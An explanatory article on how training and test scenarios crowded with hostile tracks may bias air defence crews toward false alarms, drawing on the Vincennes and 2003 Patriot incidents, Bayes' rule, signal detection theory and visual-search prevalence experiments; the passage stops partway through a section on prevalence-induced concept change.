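# Hostile-heavy base rates in air defence training and test scenarios

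## How does an air defence crew decide that an aircraft is hostile?

Air defence is the protection of ships, troops and territory against attack from the air. Its radars pick up whatever flies within range, including airliners and friendly fighters, so somebody has to sort the traffic before anyone fires. A track is a moving object that a radar system follows. The system gives each track a number, and a computer or a person gives it an identity, such as friendly, unknown or hostile. A hostile track is one the crew should engage (fire on). Non-hostile tracks, which the crew should leave alone, are friendly aircraft, civil aircraft and false returns, where the radar shows an object that does not exist.

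American crews made fatal mistakes of this kind in 1988 and 2003. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian small boats in the Persian Gulf when its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with some 290 people on board, for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

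Friendly and civil aircraft far outnumbered attackers in both places. Crews that train on scenarios where attackers outnumber other aircraft may come to expect an enemy when there is none. How much this matters depends on how a crew decides that an aircraft is hostile.

### The two systems and their crews

Aegis is a warship combat system that connects a powerful radar, the SPY-1, to computers that track many aircraft at once and to the ship's missile launchers. The fullest public account of a crew using it under fire is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

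The crew works in the combat information centre, a room of consoles facing four large screens. An identification supervisor queries each new track and labels it. A tactical information coordinator passes reports about tracks over the ship's internal voice circuits, and an anti-air warfare coordinator is in charge of the missiles. The captain and the tactical action officer sit at the large screens, and on the Vincennes only those two could release weapons. The large screens showed a track's position, course and speed, but not its changing altitude. To get the altitude, an officer had to read it off a smaller display at his own console or hear it from somebody else. The captain of the Vincennes usually relied on his operators for such readings, so much of what he knew about any aircraft came to him by voice over a busy circuit.

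Patriot is a land-based system that the US Army designed to shoot down aircraft and later adapted to shoot down missiles as well; 18 countries operate it, according to CSIS's *Patriot*, a reference page from a Washington think tank. A battery, the basic firing unit, has one radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted cabin called the engagement control station. AFCENT, the US Air Force command for the Middle East, describes a crew of three in that cabin: a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist. They judge whether the battery may engage a track. When the officer authorises fire, an enlisted soldier launches the missile, according to the US Army's *MOS 14E* (2019), a profile of that soldier's job.

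The crew in the cabin is at the bottom of a chain of command. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above the battalion grants permission to engage (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot on and off from the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its crews after 2003.

### From radar echo to missile

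An aircraft at airliner speed covers five or six nautical miles a minute. The Vincennes first detected Flight 655 at 47 miles, and its captain wanted to decide what to do before the aircraft came much closer than ten miles. The crew therefore had about seven minutes from detection to identify the aircraft, warn it and reach a decision. The captain had less time because he didn't hear of a possible threat until some minutes after the radar detected the aircraft.

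Detecting an aircraft reveals little about its identity. The radar operators on the Vincennes could not tell an aircraft's size, so an Airbus and a fighter looked alike to them. The crew had to infer identity from circumstantial evidence, most of which was ambiguous.

The first factor was where the aircraft came from. Standing instructions in the Gulf required ships to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used, so it had that label before anyone had looked at how it flew. The general in charge of US Central Command later ordered the instruction corrected.

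A crew can next check the aircraft's route against the published airways, which airliners keep to, and against the timetable. But civil airways covered at least half of the navigable Gulf, and observers had seen Iranian military aircraft follow them too. Timetables help only when flights are punctual, and Flight 655 left 27 minutes late.

Speed overlaps in the same way. The U.S. Department of Defense put the normal climbing speed of an Airbus at 350 to 370 knots and the patrol speed of an Iranian F-14 at 350 to 400 knots. Only a fighter making an intercept, at 500 knots or more, would have stood out. Altitude separates airliners from fighters better, since crews were unlikely to see anything above 25,000 feet as a threat, but every airliner spends its first minutes below that height. During those minutes, it is more useful to know whether the aircraft is climbing, as a departing airliner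 does, or descending towards the ship.

Crews also listen for an aircraft's own radar, because different types of aircraft transmit different signals. A crew that hears nothing can't rule out either a fighter or an airliner, because a fighter pilot can leave the radar off and an airliner's weather radar has a narrow beam that may miss the ship.

A more direct method is IFF, identification friend or foe. The ship or battery sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. The query comes in several modes:

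- Modes I and II are military. The crew of the Vincennes had intelligence that Iranian F-14s were answering in Mode II with the code 1100.
- Mode III serves air traffic control, and both civil and military aircraft answer it. A related mode, Mode C, reports altitude.
- Mode IV is an encrypted military mode. A valid reply is strong evidence of a friend.

The value of a reply depends on the mode. Fogarty's team regarded Mode III as the least reliable guide, since any aircraft can answer it, and held that only Mode IV could settle a decision to fire. A Mode II reply points to a military aircraft, but a missing reply does not rule one out. Iranian F-4s that threatened US ships in April 1988 had not answered in any mode. An enemy cannot answer Mode IV, but neither can a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder or the wrong code, so a missing reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile.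 The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode IV had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many earlier training exercises.

A reply also has to be matched to the right aircraft. Aegis queried tracks automatically about once a minute and matched each reply to a track number. The identification supervisor on the Vincennes also had a second device, which accepted replies from a distance he set by hand. That setting did not follow a moving aircraft. If he left it at the distance of the airfield, he could pick up a reply from a parked military aircraft and attribute it to the airliner that had just taken off. The investigators concluded that something like this had produced the F-14 report.

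If doubt remains, the crew calls the aircraft by radio. Ships in the Gulf used two distress frequencies, one military and one civil. A briefing for newly arrived ships warned that neither Iranian military pilots nor airliners would answer on the military one. A civil pilot monitoring the civil frequency could hear the call, but the standard wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. Ships could also use flares, searchlights and warning shots, or lock a fire-control radar onto the aircraft. A radar lock is a strong warning to a fighter pilot with a radar-warning receiver, but airline crews normally have no equipment to detect it. An innocent pilot could fly on despite all these warnings, as an attacker could.

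The crew then weighs the evidence under the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a unit may fire. In the Gulf, these rules required positive identification before a crew declared an aircraft hostile, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Under this exception, a crew can fire on an aircraft whose type it has never established, because it may infer intent from a closing course and an unanswered radio call. On the Vincennes, the captain turned a firing key, the anti-air warfare coordinator selected the missile, and a supervisor at another console pressed the button that authorised firing.

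### What the computer does and what the crew does

On an Aegis ship in 1988, the computer followed tracks, calculated their course and speed, and raised alerts when an inbound track came within set distances. It could also apply simple labelling rules, such as one on the Vincennes that marked an unknown track as an assumed enemy if it flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, which no ordinary airliner does. The crew had to judge slower and lower aircraft themselves. In his endorsement of the inquiry, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this still required human judgment.

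Patriot's computer does more of this work, largely because Patriot has to deal with missiles. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then falls towards its target along a high arc. Short-range types, which soldiers call tactical ballistic missiles, arrive within minutes. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Bertuccelli, 2004), gave a flight time of three to four minutes for one Iraqi type. It estimated that a Patriot crew takes 50 to 100 seconds to get from detection to launch. Patriot crews also have to worry about anti-radiation missiles. Aircraft fire these at radars, and they steer by the radar's own transmissions. A battery's radar has to transmit to work, so these missiles threaten the crew itself. In 2003 Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles.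 The Defense Science Board noted that commanders had given it no role against aircraft.

In both modes, Patriot's radar and software detect an object and classify it, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew adds any information it has from other sources, applies the rules of engagement and checks the identity. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley accepts that engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complicated for people to control step by step, but he argues that the automatic mode gives operators few chances to intervene. He also calls its software brittle, meaning that it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous cases.

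For an Aegis crew in 1988 to shoot down an aircraft by mistake, the crew itself had to misjudge it as hostile. With Patriot in automatic mode, the software could misclassify the aircraft, and the crew then had to notice and object in time. Expecting an attack could contribute to either mistake, by distorting what the Aegis crew perceived or by making the Patriot crew slow to doubt the software.

### Training, testing and the mix of tracks

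These systems are shown artificial traffic in both crew training and operational tests. In training, operators build skill by practising procedures in simulators or in exercises with real aircraft, and they take away habits and expectations. In an operational test, typical users operate the weapon under conditions that resemble combat as closely as the testers can manage, which gives officials evidence for deciding whether to buy, field or fix it.

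In both training and testing, whoever writes the scenario chooses how many of the tracks are hostile. A mostly hostile mix can distort a crew's expectations in training. In a test, evaluators who show a system few friendly aircraft learn little about how often it would shoot at friendly aircraft. Omitting a type of track from the scenario has similar effects. Bertuccelli wrote that Patriot's console simulators did not train crews on false targets, but the claim comes from a student presentation, which is weak evidence.

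The base rate, which some researchers call prevalence, is the share of all tracks that are hostile. A crew scores a hit when it calls a hostile track hostile and a miss when it calls one harmless. Calling a non-hostile track hostile is a false alarm, as happened with the airliner in 1988 and the two jets in 2003. Bertuccelli guessed that a missed missile might kill thousands of people and that shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten, which would justify being quite ready to fire. But the figure of fewer than ten holds only for military aircraft, and Flight 655, the 1988 airliner, was carrying about 290 people.

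The same four quantities apply to a shop guard, though the stakes are lower. If 1,000 customers leave in a day and five of them have unpaid goods in their bags, the base rate of theft is 0.5 per cent. Stopping one of the five is a hit, letting one go is a miss, and stopping any of the other 995 is a false alarm. If the guard learned the job in drills where every second person was an actor with a hidden bottle, he practised at a base rate of 50 per cent, which is a hundred times higher than the rate he meets at work.

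## Why does the mix of hostile and harmless tracks change the right decision?

The shop guard's drills mislead him because a suspicious sign means less where thieves are rare. Suppose a bulging bag is ten times as common among thieves as among honest customers. In the drills, where half the people are thieves, ten out of eleven people with bulging bags are thieves. In the shop, where one customer in 200 is a thief, only about one in 21 people with bulging bags is a thief. The bag is equally good evidence in both places, but the guard should act on it in the drill and hesitate in the shop.

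### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the exact way to combine a base rate with evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a track is hostile than if it is not. When 80 per cent of tracks are hostile, the odds that a track is hostile start at 4 to 1, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises them to 40 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. When 1 per cent are hostile, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises them only to 10 to 99, or 9 per cent. A crew that moves from the first setting to the second needs evidence 396 times as strong (4 × 99) to be equally sure that a track is hostile.

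A crew with several pieces of evidence can multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio for each piece in turn, as long as each is independent of the rest. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) warn in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* that counting the same information twice doubles its weight. An officer on the Vincennes who treated a take-off from Iran and the resulting label, "unknown assumed enemy", as two grounds for suspicion would have counted one fact twice.

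People are bad at applying the rule by intuition. In a well-known puzzle, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are blue and 15 per cent are green. A witness to a night-time accident says the cab was green, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. The odds that the cab was green are 15 to 85 before the testimony, and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the odds after it are 60 to 85, a probability of 41 per cent. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) put the puzzle to university applicants and students. Their median answer was 80 per cent, and only about a tenth gave an answer close to 41 per cent.

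*On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) reports an earlier experiment that used short descriptions of people drawn from a group of engineers and lawyers. Some participants were told that 70 per cent of the group were engineers, others that 30 per cent were. The odds that a given description belonged to an engineer should have differed by a factor of 5.44 between the two sets of participants, but their answers were essentially the same (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974, *Judgment under Uncertainty*). Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to people judging by resemblance to a type, which the base rate does not affect. Bar-Hillel thought this too narrow, since the cab puzzle involves no stereotype. She argued that people ignore base rates that seem irrelevant to the case in front of them, and use them when they can see a causal connection.

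A hostile-heavy training mix could do harm even if people ignore the base rates they are told. The participants in these studies read the base rate in a sentence, whereas a trainee experiences it over a long run of cases. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that people who encounter targets that way usually become readier to say "yes" when targets are common. So a crew could plausibly pay little attention to a briefing about airliners and still carry over from the simulator a readiness to call tracks hostile.

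### The signal detection model

Bayes' rule deals with one track at a time. To work out how often a crew will be wrong over thousands of tracks, we also need a model of how the evidence varies, which signal detection theory provides. Engineers developed the theory in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists then applied it to human judgment. Swets and colleagues list "Is that plane intending to attack this ship?" among the decisions it fits.

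The model reduces everything a crew knows about a track to one number, x, the strength of the evidence that the track is hostile. Values of x for non-hostile tracks form a bell curve centred on zero, and values for hostile tracks form a second bell curve centred higher up. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) sets out the standard version, in which both curves have the same width and one unit of x is one standard deviation, the usual measure of that width. The distance between the two centres is the sensitivity, d′. Because the curves overlap, some airliners look more threatening than some attackers. The crew picks a value of x as its criterion and calls every track above it hostile.

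The best place for the criterion follows from Bayes' rule. Let p be the hostile share of tracks. Calling a track hostile is the cheaper bet when the odds that it is hostile, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. That happens when the likelihood ratio is greater than

β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

For two bell curves of this kind, the likelihood ratio at any point x is e (about 2.718) raised to the power d′x − d′²/2. Setting that equal to β, taking the natural logarithm (ln) and solving for x gives the best criterion:

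x* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The first term is the point halfway between the two curves, where the criterion belongs if hostile and non-hostile tracks are equally common and the two mistakes have equal costs. The second term raises the criterion when hostile tracks are rare or false alarms have a high cost, and lowers it in the opposite cases. (Textbooks often measure the criterion from the halfway point, so the first term is zero.) "Cost" here means the whole difference between a wrong call and a right one, including any benefit lost.

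Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, stress that a criterion is optimal only for a stated goal. The criterion used here minimises the average harm from mistakes. A commander who would accept only a fixed rate of false alarms, however many hostile tracks were missed, would set it differently.

### A worked example

Suppose a crew has a sensitivity of d′ = 2 and, to begin with, that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. In training, 80 per cent of tracks are hostile, so β is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the best criterion is 1 + ln(0.25)/2, or 0.31. The crew then moves to a place where 1 per cent of tracks are hostile. The last column gives precision, the share of "hostile" calls that are correct.

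| Hostile share | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Criterion | Hostile tracks called hostile | Non-hostile tracks called hostile | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Equal | 0.31 | 95% | 38% | 91% |
| 1% | Equal, criterion kept from training | 0.31 | 95% | 38% | 2.5% |
| 1% | Equal | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 67% |
| 1% | 10 times | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 22% |
| 1% | 100 times | 0.99 | 84% | 16% | 5% |

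Out of 10,000 tracks in the new setting, 100 are hostile. Using the criterion from training, the crew catches 95 of them but calls about 3,760 friendly or civil tracks hostile. Its eyesight, radar and judgment of evidence are as good as they were in training. The false-alarm rate of 38 per cent did little damage there because there were so few harmless tracks to misidentify.

If the crew moves its criterion to 3.30, false alarms drop to about five, but it misses 90 of the 100 attackers. It makes about 95 mistakes, while a crew that never fired would make 100. Both would be right about 99 per cent of the time, so overall accuracy is not very informative when one kind of track is rare. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, advise against using accuracy because very different combinations of sensitivity and criterion can produce the same value.

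People probably would not go as far as 3.30, which corresponds to a β of 99. Swets and colleagues put the values seen in practice between about 1/5 for a lenient observer and 5 for a strict one. The training criterion's β of 0.25 is within that range. A crew that moved to a β of 5 would still raise about 350 false alarms in 10,000 tracks and catch 58 attackers.

The same arithmetic applies to real detectors of rare things. Swets and colleagues cite a device for finding plastic explosives in luggage that would detect 95 per cent of bombs and raise a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless bags. It would raise an estimated five million false alarms for every bomb it found.

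The hostile share of 1 per cent is only an illustration, and the right figure depends on the situation. An aircraft heading for a ship that is already in a gun battle may well be more likely to be hostile than the average track in the same region, and the crew should use the share for tracks like that one. If it is 10 per cent, the best criterion, with both kinds of error weighted equally, is 2.10, which catches 46 per cent of hostile tracks with a precision of 74 per cent. So a crew under fire has some reason to be readier to shoot than the same crew on a quiet day, but readiness that comes from the simulator is a problem.

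### When one mistake costs more than the other

Air defenders would object that a miss is much worse than a false alarm, since a single missed missile can sink a ship. The last two rows of the table therefore give misses more weight. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion falls to 2.15, and the crew catches 44 of the 100 attackers with about 160 false alarms. If it is a hundred times as bad, the crew should catch 84 and accept nearly 1,600 false alarms.

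The criterion from training is right in the new setting only if a miss is 396 times as bad as a false alarm, the same factor by which the odds changed. The ratio might be that high for a Patriot battery, since Bertuccelli's guesses about the deaths from each mistake could put it in the hundreds. The same criterion is much harder to justify for a ship that may be tracking an airliner. If the airliner has 290 people on board and only lives count, a miss would have to kill about 115,000 people. How bad a false alarm is depends on which harmless aircraft the crew might be tracking, so one criterion can't suit every track.

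People don't adjust fully to payoffs either. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment that paid four times as much for recognising a high tone as for a low one. Healthy volunteers moved their criterion by 0.13 from the halfway point, whereas the best shift was 0.4.

### Why only better discrimination reduces both mistakes

Moving the criterion always trades one mistake for the other. If a crew lowers its criterion, it fires on more attackers but also on more airliners, and raising it reduces both. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion gives a single curve, called the receiver operating characteristic. As long as a crew's sensitivity stays the same, changing its criterion only moves it to another point on the same curve.

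A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a designer can meet any demand for hits by lowering the criterion for raising an alarm. In 2000, Swets and colleagues reported that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without specifying a false-alarm rate, and that manufacturers went along.

The crew can reduce both mistakes only by telling the two kinds of track apart better, which means a larger d′. In the example, the crew had a d′ of 2, caught ten of the 100 attackers and raised five false alarms. With a d′ of 3 and a criterion of 3.40, it would catch 34 attackers and raise about three false alarms.

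Better use of existing evidence can do this. In one study that Swets and colleagues describe, six general radiologists read a set of mammograms in their usual way. Months later they read the same images with a computed probability of cancer and a checklist of features that specialists had helped to choose. At a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, their hit rate rose from 67 to 80 per cent. Alternatively, they could have kept the old hit rate and cut false alarms from 20 to 8 per cent. The gain brought them up to the specialists' level, though seeing the images a second time might have helped a little.

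### Frequency and coverage

A hostile-heavy set of scenarios can mislead a crew about both how often tracks are hostile (frequency) and which kinds of non-hostile track exist and what they look like on the crew's displays (coverage). Lynn and Barrett make a similar distinction. In their account, an observer has to estimate the base rate of targets, the similarity between targets and other things, and the payoffs, and can misjudge any of them.

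The two faults often occur together. If 40 of the 50 tracks in an exercise are hostile, the other ten have to represent every airliner, friendly fighter, helicopter and false return. But a trainer can commit either fault alone. Adding a thousand identical airliners, cruising at 35,000 feet on a published airway, would bring the frequency close to that of real traffic but teach the crew nothing about an airliner that has just taken off. Conversely, a mostly hostile exercise could include one convincing example of every harmless type.

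If the crew is wrong only about p, the share of tracks that are hostile, changing its criterion corrects the problem. The two bell curves are still where the crew thinks they are, so anyone who knows the true share can put it into the formula and get the best criterion for that crew. The crew will still make mistakes, but only those that its limited sensitivity makes unavoidable. Engineers can correct the scores of a target-recognition model in much the same way.

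Poor coverage is different because the curve for non-hostile tracks is wrong. Suppose that one in ten non-hostile tracks in the field belongs to a type that the scenarios left out, such as an airliner climbing away from an airfield that fighters also use. Suppose too that this crew can't distinguish these tracks from attackers, but knows the true hostile share and uses the criterion of 3.30. Among 10,000 tracks, 990 are lookalikes, and the crew calls 96 of them hostile. It still catches ten attackers, so its precision is 9 per cent instead of 67.

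A stricter criterion would not raise precision, because it would remove attackers and lookalikes in the same proportion. With 990 lookalikes for every 100 attackers, precision can't rise above 100 in 1,090, about 9 per cent. If firing on a lookalike were as bad as missing an attacker, the crew's best policy would be never to fire.

Assuming that the lookalikes are indistinguishable is extreme, but the problem is familiar in other fields. Swets and colleagues caution that a statistical rule loses accuracy on cases that differ substantially from those used to build it, and mention failed attempts to take rules for predicting violence in one group of people and apply them to another.

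To repair coverage, a crew needs evidence that distinguishes unfamiliar tracks from hostile ones, and practice in looking for it. Altitude readings provided that evidence for an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas, but a crew whose scenarios never included a departing airliner has had little reason to get into the habit of checking altitude.

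## What do experiments show when targets become rarer or more common?

The signal detection model gives the criterion a crew should use. Experiments can show whether people move their criterion when the mix of cases changes, and whether they carry an old criterion into a new setting. Most of this research is on visual search, where a person reports whether a display contains a target. The researchers worried about misses because they mainly had in mind airport screeners and radiologists, who look for weapons and tumours that are almost never there. A crew that trains on mostly hostile tracks has the opposite problem, false alarms, and fewer experiments deal with it.

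### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16 per cent when one display in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. The rise in misses as targets become rarer is known as the low-prevalence effect.

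The volunteers almost never reported a tool that wasn't there, whatever the prevalence. A stricter criterion should reduce false alarms as well as hits, so with almost no false alarms to reduce, it was hard to tell whether their criterion had moved. In 2007 Wolfe's group switched to simulated X-rays of baggage, a harder task in which people do raise false alarms. As targets became rarer, misses rose and false alarms fell while sensitivity changed little, as expected if people were using a stricter criterion.

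The result has held up well. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which 1 to 30 per cent of displays contained a target and one in which 40 to 60 per cent did. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much participants differ from one another. Sensitivity did not change consistently. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

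People seem to respond to the frequency of each type of target as well as to the frequency of targets overall. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied players of a baggage-screening game who searched for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the players found 92 per cent of targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

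### Are the misses only hasty responses?

An alternative explanation is that people see the rare target but press the "absent" key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested this on 20 volunteers, who looked for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half had an extra key that reversed their previous answer. Without that key, misses rose from 10 to 19 to 31 per cent as prevalence fell from 50 to 10 to 2 per cent. With it, misses were 4, 10 and 10 per cent, and the differences between the three rates were not statistically significant. Volunteers without the key also slowed down after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them about the mistake, which suggests that some had noticed it.

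Results from harder tasks suggest that prevalence affects people's judgment as well as their key presses. In the 2007 X-ray experiments, Wolfe's group penalised people for answering too quickly, and misses stayed high. Giving people a key to correct their answers didn't remove the effect in later X-ray searches either. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, review several such studies and conclude that hasty key presses account for only part of the effect. They also cite eye-tracking work in which most misses occurred because people stopped searching before they had looked directly at the target.

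The effect also appears in moving scenes. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed licensed drivers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. Sixteen drivers took part in each of the main experiments. When half of the clips contained a hazard, the drivers missed 18.2 per cent of the hazards and raised false alarms on 8.6 per cent of the other clips. When 4 per cent of the clips contained one, misses rose to 39.7 per cent and false alarms fell to 1.4 per cent. In another group, drivers could correct their answers, but misses still rose from 18.0 to 34.1 per cent.

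So correctable slips matter most when the target is obvious once someone sees it, like a hammer among toys. Identifying an aircraft from ambiguous readings is more like the harder searches.

The drivers in the first group moved their criterion in the right direction, but not far enough. Measured from the halfway point between the two bell curves, it went from 0.24 at 50 per cent prevalence to 0.99 at 4 per cent. If both mistakes are equally bad, the best criterion for observers with their sensitivity is zero at 50 per cent and about 1.26 at 4 per cent. The drivers made about 60 per cent of the ideal shift, even though they learned the right answer after every clip.

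### Common targets

In 2010 Wolfe and Michael Van Wert raised target prevalence to 98 per cent, and false alarms rose markedly. Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*, an article on Wolfe's research, also reports that searches for common objects produce far more false positives.

Wolfe and Van Wert explained both effects with two decisions that a searcher makes: how much evidence to require before calling an item a target, and how long to keep looking before giving up. When targets are rare, people require more evidence and give up sooner. Only the decision about evidence carries over directly to an air defence crew judging a track, because the radar has already found the track and the crew does not need to decide when to stop looking for it.

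*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, a study of people looking for explosive hazards, describes that decision as a process of accumulating evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "distractor". In this model, people start closer to the "target" boundary when targets are common, so weaker evidence is enough to reach it. The starting point works much like the odds before the evidence in Bayes' rule.

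Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared target prevalences of 80 and 20 per cent. The 80 per cent condition matches the training scenario in the worked example. The 106 participants looked for a letter T among Ls and learned after each answer whether it was right. They missed more Ts when Ts were rare, and were quicker to say that none was present. The source is a conference abstract, and a T is easier to recognise than an attacker, but the study extends the effect to a setting where most displays contain a target.

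Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew by about half a standard deviation for every ten percentage points between the two prevalences. But they compared conditions only 25 to 48 points apart, so using this result to predict the shift in a crew that goes from 80 per cent hostile tracks to 1 per cent, a change of 79 points, would be guesswork.

### Carry-over from practice

The 2007 study contains the best-known evidence that people may not reset a criterion learned in training as soon as the mix changes. If they did, the criterion would do little harm.

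Wolfe's group gave people long blocks of X-ray images in which targets were rare, and did not tell them whether their answers were right. Between these blocks came short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback on every answer. The observers became more willing to say "present", and stayed that way when they returned to the rare-target blocks. According to Caruso and colleagues, the observers used the bursts to estimate how common targets were in general, because only then did anyone tell them the right answers. The same procedure worked in a 2013 study of newly trained airport screeners.

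The researchers intended the burst of common weapons as a remedy for missing rare ones. Screeners miss rare weapons because their criterion for reporting a weapon is too strict for the stakes, and the burst loosens it. Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, which inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-rays screeners check at work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that extra test trials help mainly by changing people's estimates of how common a particular target is. The trials help even without feedback, though feedback adds to the benefit.

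Whether a looser criterion is good or bad depends on what follows a false alarm. Based on the road-hazard results, a driver who watched 1,000 clips, 40 of them containing a hazard, would miss about 16 hazards and raise 13 false alarms with the criterion from the 4 per cent session. With the criterion from the 50 per cent session, the driver would miss about seven hazards and raise 83 false alarms. The driver would therefore catch about nine more hazards but raise about 70 more false alarms.

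Practice that makes baggage screening safer could make a missile crew more dangerous, because the crew's false alarms can have worse consequences. An airport would gladly search 70 more harmless suitcases to keep nine more weapons off aircraft. If the clips were radar tracks, the crew would identify nine more attackers but wrongly call 70 more harmless aircraft hostile. The crew might catch some of those mistakes before firing, for instance by querying the aircraft again, but it can't look inside the aircraft or undo a mistaken launch.

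Later work gives some idea of when carry-over occurs. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), Wolfe had a large group of online volunteers judge pictures of skin lesions in two successive blocks. Each block had high or low prevalence, with or without feedback, which gave 16 sequences. A block of rare targets with feedback made people stricter in whichever kind of block came next. A crew might likewise carry too much caution from a quiet spell into a real attack.

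Carry-over also depends on how similar the tasks are. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, mixed two search tasks. In one, the target was present 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the time, and in the other always 50 per cent. The prevalence of the first task affected performance in the second only when both used identical items. If air defence works the same way, carry-over should be strongest from the most realistic simulators, which reproduce the real console and its symbols.

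People can adapt when the mix changes, though. Half of Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers moved from common tools to rare ones and half moved the other way, and the order made no systematic difference. In the study by Kosovicheva and colleagues, which separated its two sessions by at least a day, drivers who went from common hazards to rare ones with full feedback still became much stricter. Fleck and Mitroff displayed the prevalence level on the screen before each set of trials, and the drivers had feedback, but the observers in the 2007 carry-over experiment had neither during the rare-target blocks. People seem most likely to keep an old criterion when they have no good way of finding out that the mix has changed.

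### What feedback does

Kosovicheva and colleagues tested feedback directly by repeating their road-hazard experiment with new groups of drivers. The criterion in this table is again the distance from the halfway point, and a higher number means a stricter driver.

| Feedback | Misses, 50% prevalence | Misses, 4% prevalence | Criterion, 50% | Criterion, 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every answer | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
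| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| None after individual answers | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The drivers had all practised on 40 clips, half of which contained hazards. The researchers then told them that hazards would be relatively rare in the 4 per cent session, but without feedback on individual answers, the drivers hardly changed their criterion. This strengthens the suspicion that a briefing would not correct the effect of a hostile-heavy simulator.

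Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers also had no feedback, but they still showed the low-prevalence effect. This is most likely because tools were easy to recognise, so the volunteers could see how rare the tools were. People judging ambiguous cases can't count targets as easily, because they don't know which of their answers were right.

Warning drivers made no significant difference either. In a further experiment, Kosovicheva and colleagues told half of 32 drivers that people often miss rare events and urged them to watch for such events. Across both groups, drivers missed 36.6 per cent of hazards when one clip in ten contained one and 56.9 per cent when one in a hundred did. Each driver saw only five hazards in the rarer condition, so a modest benefit from the warning could have gone undetected.

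Across all the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, feedback after every answer increased the shift in criterion by about one standard deviation, but summaries at the end of a block had no reliable effect. That comparison uses only six estimates from a single publication, but it matters for air defence, where a crew may not learn how it did until the debriefing.

Exaggerated feedback can also change how readily people report a target. In a 2025 mammogram experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, Kunar's group told participants they had missed more cancers than they really had. The participants became too ready to report cancer, even though it was rare, which reversed the usual effect. An instructor who dwells on every attacker that got through but says little about the airliners might influence a crew in a similar way.

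### When rare targets produce more false alarms

In some experiments, people call more things targets as targets become rarer. David Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change in 2018. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes their experiment, in which people sorted dots that ranged from mostly blue to mostly purple. Once people were used to an even mix, blue dots became rare, and they began calling purplish dots blue, which they would not have done before.

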